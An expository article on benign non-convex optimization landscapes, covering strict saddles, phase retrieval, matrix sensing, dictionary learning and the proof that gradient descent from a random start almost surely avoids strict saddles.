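# Benign non-convex landscapes and saddle-point escape: when gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum

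## Critical points, saddles and what makes a non-convex problem easy

Optimisation means finding the input, a list of n real numbers called the unknowns, at which a function takes its smallest value. The function is called the objective. In machine learning it is often the loss, which measures how badly a model fits its data. A convex objective is shaped like a bowl, meaning that the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Any point where the slope of such a function vanishes is a global minimum, a point with no lower point anywhere, so a method that keeps moving downhill ends at one. Most objectives in machine learning, and many in signal processing, are not convex. They may have several valleys of different depths, and flat places that are not valleys. Some non-convex objectives are still easy, in that moving downhill from a random start leads to a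 global minimum, and mathematicians can prove this for several of them.

Gradient descent is the simplest way of walking downhill. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the n first derivatives of f at x, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. From a starting point x₀ the method repeats

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ),

where the step size η is a small positive number. How small it must be depends on how fast the gradient can change. Suppose ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y; L is then the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. With η at most 1/L, each step lowers f by at least (η/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖², as Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) show in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*. A function with a lower bound cannot keep losing height at a fixed rate, so the gradient has to shrink towards zero. Gradient descent therefore heads for critical points, the points where the gradient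 is zero, and on a non-convex function not every critical point is a minimum.

Second derivatives help to tell them apart. The Hessian is the n × n matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of f along n perpendicular directions: positive where f curves up, negative where it curves down. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, work through a function of two variables that is small enough to picture:

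f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

The graph of f has two hollows with a low pass between them. The gradient is (x, y³ − y), which vanishes only at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. At (0, 1) and (0, −1) the curvatures are 1 and 2, so each point is the bottom of a hollow. Both are global minima, since f equals −¼ at each. At the origin, the top of the pass, the curvature is 1 along x and −1 along y.

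A gradient step multiplies x by 1 − η and sends y to (1 + η)y − ηy³. A run that starts on the line y = 0 converges to the origin. A run that starts just off the line escapes, but slowly. From (1, 0.01) with η = 0.1, y grows by about 10% per step and takes about fifty steps to reach order 1.

### Sorting the critical points

A local minimum is a point with no lower point in its immediate neighbourhood, and it is spurious if a lower point exists elsewhere. A saddle is a critical point with both higher and lower points arbitrarily close to it. The Hessian is enough to classify most critical points, as in these examples, which all have their critical point at the origin.

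| Critical point | Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | none negative | x² + y², x² + y⁴ |
| Strict saddle | at least one negative | x² − y², and by convention the maximum −x² − y² |
| Degenerate saddle | none negative, at least one zero | x² − y⁴, x³ − y³ |

The convention in the middle row is common because a minimiser can lower the function from a local maximum as it can from a saddle, by moving along a direction of negative curvature. The bottom row is the difficult case. *When Are Nonconvex Problems Not Scary?* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) compares x² − y² with x³ − y³. At the origin the second function has a zero gradient and a zero Hessian, yet it falls as soon as x turns negative. This decrease appears only in the third derivatives, so the first and second derivatives at the origin cannot distinguish this saddle from a flat-bottomed minimum.

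A critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue is called a second-order stationary point. These points include every local minimum, every degenerate saddle, and very flat maxima such as the one −x⁴ − y⁴ has at the origin.

### Why the general problem is hard

Minimising an arbitrary non-convex function globally is NP-hard: a method that solved every instance in polynomial time would prove P = NP. The reason is that even a polynomial of degree four can encode a combinatorial puzzle. Take a graph with n vertices and ask whether it contains a clique of size k, that is, k vertices with an edge between every two. Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, use the polynomial

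g(x) = (x₁ + … + xₙ − 2k + n)² + n² Σᵢ (xᵢ² − 1)² + Σ (xᵢ + 1)²(xⱼ + 1)²,

where the last sum runs over the pairs of vertices with no edge between them. The middle term vanishes only if every xᵢ is +1 (vertex in the clique) or −1 (vertex out). The opening term then vanishes only if exactly k vertices are in, and the last only if no two of them lack an edge. So g reaches zero exactly when the clique exists. Ahmadi and Hall also prove that g is at least 1 everywhere when it does not, which means that even a rough estimate of the minimum value would settle the question.

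Looking only for a local minimum does not make non-convex optimization easy in general. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given point is a local minimum of a degree-four polynomial. Their proof relies on the hardness of deciding whether a symmetric matrix Q satisfies vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v without negative entries. Substituting vᵢ = xᵢ² turns this expression into a quartic in x whose gradient and Hessian both vanish at the origin, whatever Q is. The origin is a local minimum if Q satisfies the condition. Otherwise there are lower points arbitrarily close to the origin, and finding one is as hard as the matrix problem.

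Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) show in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* that checking whether a point is a local minimum of a polynomial takes polynomial time up to degree three and is NP-hard from degree four on. Checking that a point is second-order stationary takes polynomial time at any degree, since it needs only the gradient and a test of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Finding a local minimum of a quartic is also hard, because even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, as Ahmadi and Zhang prove in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (2020).

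### Two properties that remove the difficulty

The hard instances owe their hardness to two features, spurious local minima and degenerate saddles. An objective has a benign landscape if it has neither:

1. every local minimum is global;
2. every other critical point is a strict saddle.

On such an objective, as Jin and colleagues point out, every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. The Hessian at a second-order stationary point has no negative eigenvalue, so the point is not a strict saddle. By the second property it must then be a local minimum, and by the first it is global. The converse holds for any smooth function, because a global minimum always has zero gradient and no negative curvature. On a benign landscape, a computer can therefore check whether a point is a global minimum using only the gradient and Hessian there, which nobody can do efficiently in general.

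Exact critical points are not quite enough, however, because an algorithm that runs for a finite time rarely lands on one. Ahmadi and Hall construct an extreme case. Let q₁, …, qₛ be quadratic polynomials with a common zero that is hard to find, and set

f(x, w) = eʷ · (q₁(x)² + … + qₛ(x)²).

The derivative of f with respect to w is f itself, so the gradient can vanish only where f = 0. Every critical point is thus a global minimum, and f has no saddles. Yet a polynomial-time method for finding a critical point would refute the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no fast method recovers a small clique planted in a random graph. It would also yield a fast method for computing Nash equilibria of two-player games. Gradient descent can send w towards −∞, lowering f forever without solving the equations.

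The working definition for this reason contains numbers. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, and Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, use a slightly looser form. For positive numbers θ, γ and ζ, a function is (θ, γ, ζ)-strict saddle if every point x satisfies at least one of three conditions:

- the gradient is large: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ θ;
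- the curvature is clearly negative in some direction: the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most −γ;
- x lies within distance ζ of a local minimum.

The two-hollow function is (θ, ¼, 4θ/3)-strict saddle for every θ > 0. Where |y| ≤ ½, the curvature along y is 3y² − 1 ≤ −¼, so the middle condition holds with γ = ¼. Where |y| > ½, ‖∇f‖ is at least ¾ times the distance to the nearer minimum, so a point with gradient norm below θ lies within 4θ/3 of that minimum. The exponential example is not strict saddle for any choice of parameters. If x is fixed at a point that does not solve the equations, the gradient and curvature both tend to zero as w decreases, while the distance to the solutions stays the same.

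Jin and colleagues call a point ε-second-order stationary if its gradient has norm at most ε and no eigenvalue of its Hessian lies below −√(ρε), where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. If ε < θ and √(ρε) < γ, such a point cannot satisfy the first two of the three conditions in the definition above, so it must lie within ζ of a local minimum. If every local minimum is global, the point is near a solution.

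The 2015 definition also required f to be strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction) around each minimum, as did the version by Sun and colleagues. This makes the final approach fast, but it excludes objectives whose minima form a continuous family, since the curvature along the family is zero. The size of the constants also matters. For phase retrieval with a solution of length 1, Sun and colleagues report a negative-curvature constant that does not depend on the dimension, but a gradient threshold that shrinks like 1/(n log m), where m is the number of measurements. Large regions can therefore be nearly flat in high dimension and still satisfy the definition. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) describes the property as conjectured for many real-world functions but proved only for particular problems.

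### Two recovery problems

In phase retrieval the unknown is a vector x* of n numbers, and the data are m squared measurements yᵢ = (aᵢᵀx*)² with known vectors aᵢ, which theorists usually take to be Gaussian. Squaring destroys the signs, or the phases if the numbers are complex. The least-squares objective is

f(x) = (1/4m) Σᵢ ((aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ)².

The problem arises in X-ray crystallography, where a detector records the intensity of the waves that a specimen scatters but not their phase, and the crystallographer wants to recover the specimen (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018, *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*). The objective f is not convex, because a convex function never rises between two global minima. Both x* and −x* fit the data perfectly, so f is zero at each, but it is positive at the origin, halfway between them. The origin is also a critical point. The Hessian there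 is −(1/m) Σᵢ yᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, so f curves down in at least one direction and up in none, which makes the origin a strict saddle in the convention above.

Matrix sensing replaces the vector with a matrix M* of low rank r. In the symmetric case M* is n × n and equals X*X*ᵀ for some matrix X* with n rows and r columns. The data are m linear measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩, each the sum of the entries of M* weighted by the entries of a known matrix Aᵢ. The objective is

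f(X) = (1/4m) Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩ − yᵢ)².

This objective is a convex quadratic in the product XXᵀ, but it is non-convex in X. Practitioners accept the non-convexity because X has only nr entries instead of n², whereas the convex alternatives that Chi and colleagues review often require computation at least cubic in the matrix size. When the rank is 1 and Aᵢ = aᵢaᵢᵀ, the problem becomes phase retrieval. When the rank is 2 or more, rotating the columns of X* among themselves leaves X*X*ᵀ unchanged, so the global minima form a continuous family, which rules out strong convexity.

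How well the measurements determine M* depends on the restricted isometry constant δ, the smallest number for which

(1 − δ)‖M‖² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖M‖²

holds for every matrix M up to a given rank, where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A use close to everyday life is the prediction of film ratings from the few that users have given. Each measurement then reads off one entry of a users-by-films matrix, and the problem has its own name, matrix completion. It needs further assumptions, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry nobody observed would measure as zero, and no δ below 1 allows that.

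### A short history

Baldi and Hornik gave an early example in 1989, when they proved that the squared error of a linear neural network with one hidden layer has no spurious local minima. The general theory came in 2015, when Ge and colleagues named the strict-saddle property and proved that stochastic gradient descent with added noise comes close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. They applied the result to tensor decomposition, which splits a multi-way array of numbers into simple components. In the same year Sun, Qu and Wright grouped dictionary learning, phase retrieval, tensor decomposition and other problems into one class with benign landscapes, and gave a method that uses the Hessian to leave saddles. *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (2016) followed with the analysis for phase retrieval. Plain gradient descent seemed to work without added noise or the Hessian,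 and in an experiment with 100 random starts it reliably found solutions of the same quality. Lee and colleagues gave a reason in 2016 by proving that, from a random start and with a small enough step, gradient descent converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. Researchers are still adding problems to the class. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) proves a benign landscape for measurements through coded masks, which are closer to real optics than Gaussian vectors, when the factor has more columns than the solution needs.

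For any particular problem, three questions remain. The first is whether the landscape is benign for the m measurements in hand, and not only for the average over infinitely many. The two landscapes can differ, as *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) demonstrates for robust phase retrieval, a variant with a non-smooth loss. The second is whether the method avoids the strict saddles, and the third is how long it takes. A benign landscape does not guarantee that the method is fast, since *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent* (2018) points to strict-saddle functions on which gradient descent from a random start is not efficient.

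## How a landscape is proved to have no bad minima

The most direct proof lists every critical point and computes the curvature at each. That is possible for the leading-eigenvector problem, which asks for the rank-one matrix closest to a known matrix M. Chi and colleagues use it as a warm-up because several harder problems, matrix sensing among them, are randomised versions or extensions of it. The objective is

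f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖²,

where M is symmetric with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0 and perpendicular unit eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ.

### The eigenvector problem in full

To find the derivatives, move from x to x + d and write E for the error xxᵀ − M. The new error is

(x + d)(x + d)ᵀ − M = E + (xdᵀ + dxᵀ) + ddᵀ.

A quarter of its squared norm contains one term linear in d, namely ½⟨E, xdᵀ + dxᵀ⟩ = dᵀEx. The gradient is therefore

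∇f(x) = (xxᵀ − M)x.

The terms quadratic in d are ¼‖xdᵀ + dxᵀ‖² + ½dᵀEd, and the norm in the first of them expands to 2‖x‖²‖d‖² + 2(xᵀd)². Since the quadratic terms must equal ½dᵀ∇²f(x)d, the Hessian is

∇²f(x) = ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M.

Jin and colleagues give the same two formulas for an objective with ½ in front, which removes a factor of 2 but doesn't change the critical points or any signs.

The gradient vanishes when Mx = ‖x‖²x, so x is either zero or an eigenvector of M whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. The critical points are thus 0 and ±√λₖuₖ for each k. At ±√λₖuₖ the curvature is 2λₖ along uₖ and λₖ − λᵢ along every other uᵢ. For k = 1 these curvatures are all positive, so ±√λ₁u₁ are local minima. At every other critical point f curves down along u₁, with curvature λₖ − λ₁ at ±√λₖuₖ and −λ₁ at the origin, so none of them is a local minimum. Since f grows without limit far from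 the origin, it has a global minimum, which must be at √λ₁u₁ or −√λ₁u₁. These two points have the same loss, so both are global minima and the landscape is benign.

With M = diag(3, 1) the list is short enough to check by hand.

| Critical point | Loss | Hessian | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (±√3, 0) | 0.25 | diag(6, 2) | global minima |
| (0, ±1) | 2.25 | diag(−2, 2) | strict saddles |
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | diag(−3, −1) | local maximum |

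The smallest loss is not zero because M has rank 2 and xxᵀ has rank 1.

As the gap λ₁ − λ₂ shrinks, the saddles and minima each become flatter in one direction. With M = diag(3, 2.99), the curvature at the saddles (0, ±√2.99) is only −0.01 in the downward direction, and the minima are almost flat along the second axis. Chi and colleagues prove that once gradient descent with η = 1/(4.5λ₁) is close enough to a minimum, each step multiplies its distance from that minimum by at most 1 − (λ₁ − λ₂)/(18λ₁). This bound is about 0.96 for diag(3, 1) and 0.9998 for diag(3, 2.99). If λ₁ = λ₂, the minima form a circle, and the landscape is still benign because the loss curves down towards the circle at every other critical point.

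### Testing a single direction

Listing the critical points was easy because M was known. In matrix sensing, the corresponding equation contains m random matrices and cannot be solved in closed form. Ge and colleagues (2017) avoid solving it by taking an arbitrary critical point and computing the curvature along the line that joins it to the nearest copy of the solution.

Start with the case where the whole of M* = X*X*ᵀ is visible, so that f(X) = ¼‖XXᵀ − M*‖². Every rotation or reflection of the columns of X* is an equally good solution. Let Y be the one nearest to X, let Δ = X − Y, and let E = XXᵀ − M* as before. Substituting Y = X − Δ into M* = YYᵀ gives

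XΔᵀ + ΔXᵀ = E + ΔΔᵀ.

The expansion used for the eigenvector problem now gives the slope of f along Δ as ½⟨E, E + ΔΔᵀ⟩ and the curvature as ½‖E + ΔΔᵀ‖² + ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩. At a critical point the slope is zero, so ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ = −‖E‖², and the curvature simplifies to

½‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − (3/2)‖E‖².

Ge and colleagues prove that ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² is at most 2‖E‖². The curvature is then at most −½‖E‖², which is negative unless XXᵀ = M*. Every critical point is therefore either a solution or a strict saddle, which establishes both parts of the benign property.

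The inequality depends on Y being the nearest copy. In the rank-one case, with vectors x and y,

2‖E‖² − ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² = (‖x‖² − ‖y‖²)² + 4(xᵀy)‖x − y‖².

The right-hand side is nonnegative if xᵀy ≥ 0, which holds when y is at least as close to x as −y is. Choosing the wrong sign for y can break the bound. For example, if y = −x, the error E is zero but Δ = 2x.

As a check, let M* = diag(3, 1) and X = diag(0, 1). This X is a critical point that includes the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 but not the one with eigenvalue 3. Here E = diag(−3, 0) and Δ = diag(−√3, 0), so the formula gives 9/2 − 27/2 = −9. Since ‖Δ‖² = 3, the curvature is −3 per unit of squared length.

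Nothing in the derivation needed the ordinary norm. It holds equally when the measured size (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, ·⟩² replaces ‖·‖², which turns f into the matrix sensing loss. The matrix E has rank at most 2r, and if the measurements have restricted isometry constant δ at that rank, the two sizes differ by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The curvature along Δ is then at most

½(1 + δ)‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − (3/2)(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ −½(1 − 5δ)‖E‖²,

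which is negative for δ below 1/5, a threshold that later work on matrix sensing improves. Ge and colleagues state the result at δ = 1/10, which leaves room for points where the gradient is small but not zero. For a loss scaled twice as large as this one, they obtain the strict-saddle property with parameters (ε, 0.2σ, 20ε/σ), where σ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M*.

Other low-rank problems must be modified before the argument applies. If M* is rectangular, the factors U and V in UVᵀ can become very different in scale. For example, diag(1/ε, ε) times diag(ε, 1/ε) is the identity however small ε is. Adding the penalty ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖² prevents this, and stacking U on top of V then reduces the problem to the symmetric case.

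In matrix completion, sampling can miss the few entries that matter, so Ge and colleagues assume that M* is incoherent, meaning that no row of its matrix of r unit eigenvectors is longer than √(μr/n) for some modest μ. They also penalize rows of X longer than a chosen length. They then prove that all rows are short at any critical point, that sampling nearly preserves the relevant sizes when the rows are short, and that the penalty adds little upward curvature along Δ. They treat measurement noise as another term whose contribution along Δ must stay small.

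### Where the equal minima and the saddles come from

A symmetry of a function is a transformation of the unknowns that leaves the function's value unchanged. For example, rotating the columns of X is a symmetry of the loss above. In *From Symmetry to Geometry*, Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020) attribute many benign landscapes to such symmetries, which turn one global minimum into another. In the problems they survey, the other critical points are balanced mixtures of several copies of the solution, and the function curves down in the directions that break this balance.

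The table for diag(3, 1) gives a small example of this. Flipping the sign of x swaps the two minima. The origin and each saddle are equally far from both minima, and at each of these points f decreases along the first axis towards either minimum.

With two columns in X, where the symmetry is a rotation, the critical points are the matrices for which XXᵀ is 0, diag(0, 1), diag(3, 0) or diag(3, 1), with losses 2.5, 2.25, 0.25 and 0. At each one, every diagonal entry of XXᵀ either matches the solution or is zero. The point with XXᵀ = diag(3, 0) gave the lowest loss possible with one column, but with two it is a saddle, because the spare column can grow along the second axis, where the curvature is −1.

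Dictionary learning has a discrete symmetry instead. Each data vector combines a few vectors, called atoms, from an unknown dictionary, and the task is to recover the atoms. One way to find an atom is to search the unit sphere for a vector q whose inner products with the data are mostly close to zero. In the simplest version, the atoms are the coordinate axes and each data vector is a multiple of one atom. The search then minimises a smoothed version of |q₁| + … + |qₙ| over the sphere, and reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves this function unchanged.

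*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent* gives all the critical points: take any non-zero vector with entries −1, 0 and 1 and scale it to length 1. There are 3ⁿ − 1 of them. For n = 3 the 26 points sit like the parts of a cube:

- the 6 face centres, such as (1, 0, 0), are single atoms, with a loss of about 1, and are the minima;
- the 12 edge midpoints, such as (1, 1, 0)/√2, mix two atoms, with a loss of about 1.41, and are saddles;
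- the 8 corners, such as (1, 1, 1)/√3, mix all three, with a loss of about 1.73, and are maxima.

At an edge midpoint, the loss falls towards either of the two atoms in the mixture and rises towards the third. In general, a mixture of k atoms has k − 1 independent downward directions, so the critical points with the highest loss have the most downward directions. For n = 30 there are 60 minima and about 2 × 10¹⁴ other critical points. The landscape is still benign, because the definition restricts the kind of critical points but not their number.

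Symmetry suggests where to look for saddles, but it doesn't prove that a landscape has no bad minima. Zhang and colleagues note that it is easy to construct symmetric functions with bad minima, and they call the existing mathematics "in places ugly and brittle". One of their own examples has bad minima. A signal consists of a short motif that recurs at a few unknown times, and the task is to recover both the motif and the times. Delaying the motif and advancing the times by the same amount leaves the signal unchanged. But a computer has to store the motif in a window of fixed length, so part of a delayed copy is cut off. Near each cut-off copy there is a local minimum with a higher loss than the true motif. Exact recovery is still possible by finding one of these minima and then refining it.

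### From the average loss to the loss in hand

The direction test suits matrix sensing because one number, δ, summarises the measurements. For many other problems it is easier to first study the population loss, which often has a simple formula because it averages over all possible data, and then show that the empirical loss is close enough to it to have the same shape. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) developed this two-step method in a general form.

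One of their applications is classification. Each example has a vector aᵢ of n features and a label yᵢ that is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is s(aᵢᵀx*), where s is a smooth increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The loss

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − s(aᵢᵀx))²

is not convex. The population step takes one line. The slope of the population loss at x along the direction x − x* is

2 E[(s(aᵀx) − s(aᵀx*)) · s′(aᵀx) · (aᵀx − aᵀx*)],

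where E denotes the average over the features. Because s is increasing, the first and last factors have the same sign and the middle one is positive. If the features vary in every direction, the slope is positive unless x = x*, so x* is the only critical point.

The remaining step is to extend the result from the population loss to the empirical loss on m examples. The proof has to bound the differences between the two losses' gradients and Hessians at all points at once, because functions with similar values can have different numbers of minima. For example, x² + 0.01 sin(100x) never differs from x² by more than 0.01, yet it has about sixteen local minima because its derivative differs from that of x² by as much as 1. Mei and colleagues show that for m above a constant times n log n, with high probability, the empirical and population gradients differ by at most a constant times √(n log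 m / m) everywhere in a ball of fixed radius. The same bound, with another constant, holds for the Hessians.

To see why this suffices, suppose that wherever the population gradient has norm at most θ, the smallest eigenvalue of the population Hessian is either above γ or below −γ. Suppose also that m is large enough to keep the empirical gradient within θ/2 of the population gradient, and the empirical Hessian within γ/2 of the population Hessian. Where the norm of the population gradient exceeds θ, the empirical gradient is nonzero. Where the population Hessian has an eigenvalue below −γ, the empirical Hessian has one below −γ/2, so any critical point there is a strict saddle. New minima could therefore appear only in the regions where the population loss curves upwards in all directions. Li, Tang and Wakin (2019) prove in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population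 Risk* that the empirical and population losses have the same number of minima in each such connected region, either one or zero.

The classification loss has a single local minimum, which lies within distance of order √(n log m / m) of x*. Mei and colleagues prove the same for regression with a bounded loss that limits the influence of outliers. If only k entries of x* are non-zero, a penalty on the absolute values of the entries reduces the number of examples needed to about k log² n, which can be far less than n.

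#### What the transfer requires

The theorem of Mei and colleagues requires that, for the loss of a single example, the gradient's random fluctuations have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the second derivatives have tails no heavier than an exponential's, and the Hessian changes smoothly with the unknowns. Losses with kinks, such as that of robust phase retrieval, violate the last condition. The usual phase retrieval loss is smooth but contains fourth powers of Gaussian variables, which are occasionally very large. Li and colleagues need m to grow like n² to keep its gradients and Hessians close to their averages. They call this a technical artefact, because the conclusion doesn't need closeness in both directions.

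Mei and colleagues also have a stronger theorem, which matches every critical point of the population loss, including saddles, with one of the empirical loss. It requires all the eigenvalues of the Hessian to stay away from zero wherever the gradient is small. Low-rank problems usually violate this condition. In phase retrieval, every vector perpendicular to x* with length ‖x*‖/√3 is a saddle of the population loss. The Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue along x*, a positive one along the saddle vector, and zero eigenvalues in the other n − 2 directions.

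The weaker condition on the smallest eigenvalue alone still holds there, and Li and colleagues use it. As a result, they do not match the saddles of the empirical loss to those of the population loss. In their simulations of rank-one matrix sensing with two unknowns, the empirical loss had extra saddles even at m = 1,000. At m = 3 it could also have spurious minima, while at m = 10 its minima matched those of the population loss much more often. For higher ranks, even the global minima have flat directions, because rotating X leaves the loss unchanged. Li and colleagues remove these directions by treating all rotated copies of X as a single point.

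Even if every local minimum is close to a true solution, the minima may not all have the same loss. In phase retrieval, f(x) = f(−x) for any data, so the two minima have exactly the same loss. In dictionary learning, a finite data set uses some atoms more than others, so the symmetry between atoms is only approximate and the local minima have slightly different losses. Strictly speaking, most of them are spurious, but each is still close to a true atom, which is what the user wants.

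### Other problems with a benign landscape

In orthogonal tensor decomposition, the array is a sum of fourth powers of perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ, and finding one of them means maximising Σᵢ (vᵢᵀq)⁴ over unit vectors q. The critical points are the same 3ⁿ − 1 mixtures as in the dictionary example. A mixture of k components has value 1/k, so the single components are the maxima.

Synchronisation recovers n unknown signs from the products of pairs of them. A common relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector in the plane. If there is no noise and we reverse the vectors whose true sign is −1, the task is to make the sum of the n vectors as long as possible. At any critical point other than full alignment, some vector points in the opposite direction to the sum of the others, and turning it either way makes the sum of all n longer. Jin and colleagues list both problems among those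 where every second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

The table lists the conditions for these and other problems. In it, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of M*.

| Problem | Conditions for a benign landscape | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning, as many atoms as dimensions | random sparse coefficients, many samples; minima lie near true atoms | Zhang and colleagues |
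| Dictionary learning, more atoms than dimensions | at most three times as many atoms, and technical assumptions; the method maximises a sum of fourth powers | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tensor decomposition | perpendicular components | Ge, Huang and colleagues |
| Synchronisation of signs | signs relaxed to unit vectors in the plane; no noise | argument above |
| Matrix completion, symmetric | incoherent M*, penalty on long rows, random share of entries at least of order μ³r⁴κ⁴(log n)/n | Ge and colleagues |
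| Robust principal component analysis (a low-rank matrix with some corrupted entries) | incoherent M*, corrupted share of each row and column at most of order 1/(μrκ⁵) | Ge and colleagues |
| Centres of two Gaussian clusters | equal weights, known identical spherical shape, m at least of order n log n | Mei and colleagues |
| Phase retrieval through coded masks | factor with more columns than the solution needs | *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) |

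The loss for robust principal component analysis has no Hessian at some points, because it includes an inner minimisation over the possible corruptions. Ge and colleagues handle this by fixing the corruption at its current best value. This gives a smooth function that equals the loss at the current point and is at least as large everywhere else, so any direction that decreases the smooth function also decreases the loss.

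## Why a random starting point avoids strict saddles

A benign landscape can have many strict saddles, and gradient descent could in principle stop at any of them, but this rarely happens. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² has a strict saddle at the origin. Its gradient is (2x₁, −2x₂), so with step size η = ¼, each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. Starting from (1, 0.001), gradient descent first approaches the saddle, reaching about (0.03, 0.008) after five steps. After twenty steps, x₁ is about one millionth and x₂ is above 3. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if x₂ starts at exactly zero. The starting points with x₂ = 0 form a line, which has no area, so a point chosen at random from a square around the origin lies on it with probability zero.

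Any quadratic saddle behaves the same way. Each step multiplies the coordinate along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. For a small step size η, this factor is below 1 if λ is positive and above 1 if λ is negative. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if the starting point has no component along the directions of negative curvature. In n dimensions, these points form a set of dimension at most n − 1.

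For other functions, this argument works only close to the saddle, where a quadratic approximates f well. A random start may be far from the saddle, and a run that leaves one saddle may still approach another.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Lee and colleagues closed this gap in 2016 under these assumptions:

- f is twice continuously differentiable, and its gradient has a Lipschitz constant L that holds everywhere;
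- the step size is constant, with 0 < η < 1/L;
- the start comes from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a cube, so that it lands in any given set of zero volume with probability zero;
- the strict saddles are isolated, meaning that each has a neighbourhood with no other critical point.

The probability that gradient descent converges to a strict saddle is then zero. If every saddle is strict and the iterates converge, the limit is a local minimum with probability 1, and on a benign landscape that minimum is global.

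The assumption of isolated saddles excluded many of the problems that motivated the theorem. In phase retrieval the saddles of the population loss form a sphere, and in matrix sensing every rotation of a saddle is another saddle. Later in 2016, Panageas and Piliouras showed in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* that the assumption is unnecessary. The two groups then worked together on *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019), which extends the result to several other methods that use only gradients. These include coordinate descent, which updates one unknown at a time, and the proximal point method, which moves to the minimiser of f plus a penalty on the distance travelled.

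A random start need not have a density. For example, in the matrix problem with M* = diag(3, 1), X can start with two identical random columns. The gradient (XXᵀ − M*)X then also has identical columns, so the columns of X remain identical and XXᵀ never has rank above 1. With a small step size, the run typically converges to XXᵀ = diag(3, 0), which is a strict saddle. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) reports another failure in simulations with a product of four 5 × 5 matrices. The random starts were balanced, meaning that neighbouring factors had matching singular values and vectors. The set of balanced starts has zero volume in the space of all four factors, so the theorem does not cover them. With real matrices, these starts led to a saddle with probability ½.

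Gradient descent can still converge to a saddle from exceptional starting points. *Reachability of gradient descent* (Josz and Ouyang, 2025) proves this for functions that have an L-Lipschitz gradient and a graph described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. If the steps are at most 1/L and their sum is infinite, every critical point other than a local maximum is the limit of gradient descent from some other starting point. The guarantee that gradient descent avoids strict saddles therefore cannot cover every starting point.

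### The proof

The proof treats gradient descent as repeated application of one map, g(x) = x − η∇f(x). A critical point x* is a fixed point of this map, since g(x*) = x*. Near x* the map is close to its linear approximation, whose matrix is

Dg(x*) = I − η∇²f(x*).

The eigenvalues of Dg(x*) are 1 − ηλ, where λ runs over the eigenvalues of the Hessian at x*. At a strict saddle some λ is negative, so 1 − ηλ exceeds 1 for every step size η > 0, and the map pushes nearby points away from x* along the corresponding eigenvector.

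The centre-stable manifold theorem extends this linear picture to g itself. There is a small ball B around x* and a surface W through x* such that any run that stays in B forever lies on W. A run off W gets further from it by a factor above 1 at every step, so it must eventually leave B. W is tangent at x* to the eigenvectors of Dg(x*) whose eigenvalues have size at most 1, so its dimension is at most n − 1 and its volume is zero. In the two-hollow example f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², the surface at the origin is a segment of the line y = 0.

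A run that converges to x* eventually enters B and stays there. It is therefore on W at some step T, so its starting point is in the set of points that g carries into W in T steps. Since T can depend on the starting point, the proof takes the union of these sets over T = 0, 1, 2, .... A countable union of sets of zero volume has zero volume, so it remains to show that each set has zero volume, which requires the bound on the step size.

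If η < 1/L, then g maps different points to different points. If g(x) = g(y), then ‖x − y‖ = η‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ηL‖x − y‖, and since ηL < 1, x must equal y. Every eigenvalue of Dg is at least 1 − ηL at every point, so g multiplies volumes by at least (1 − ηL)ⁿ. The preimage of a set under g therefore has at most 1/(1 − ηL)ⁿ times the set's volume. This factor is finite (1,024 for η = 1/(2L) and n = 10), so the preimage of a set with zero volume also has zero volume.

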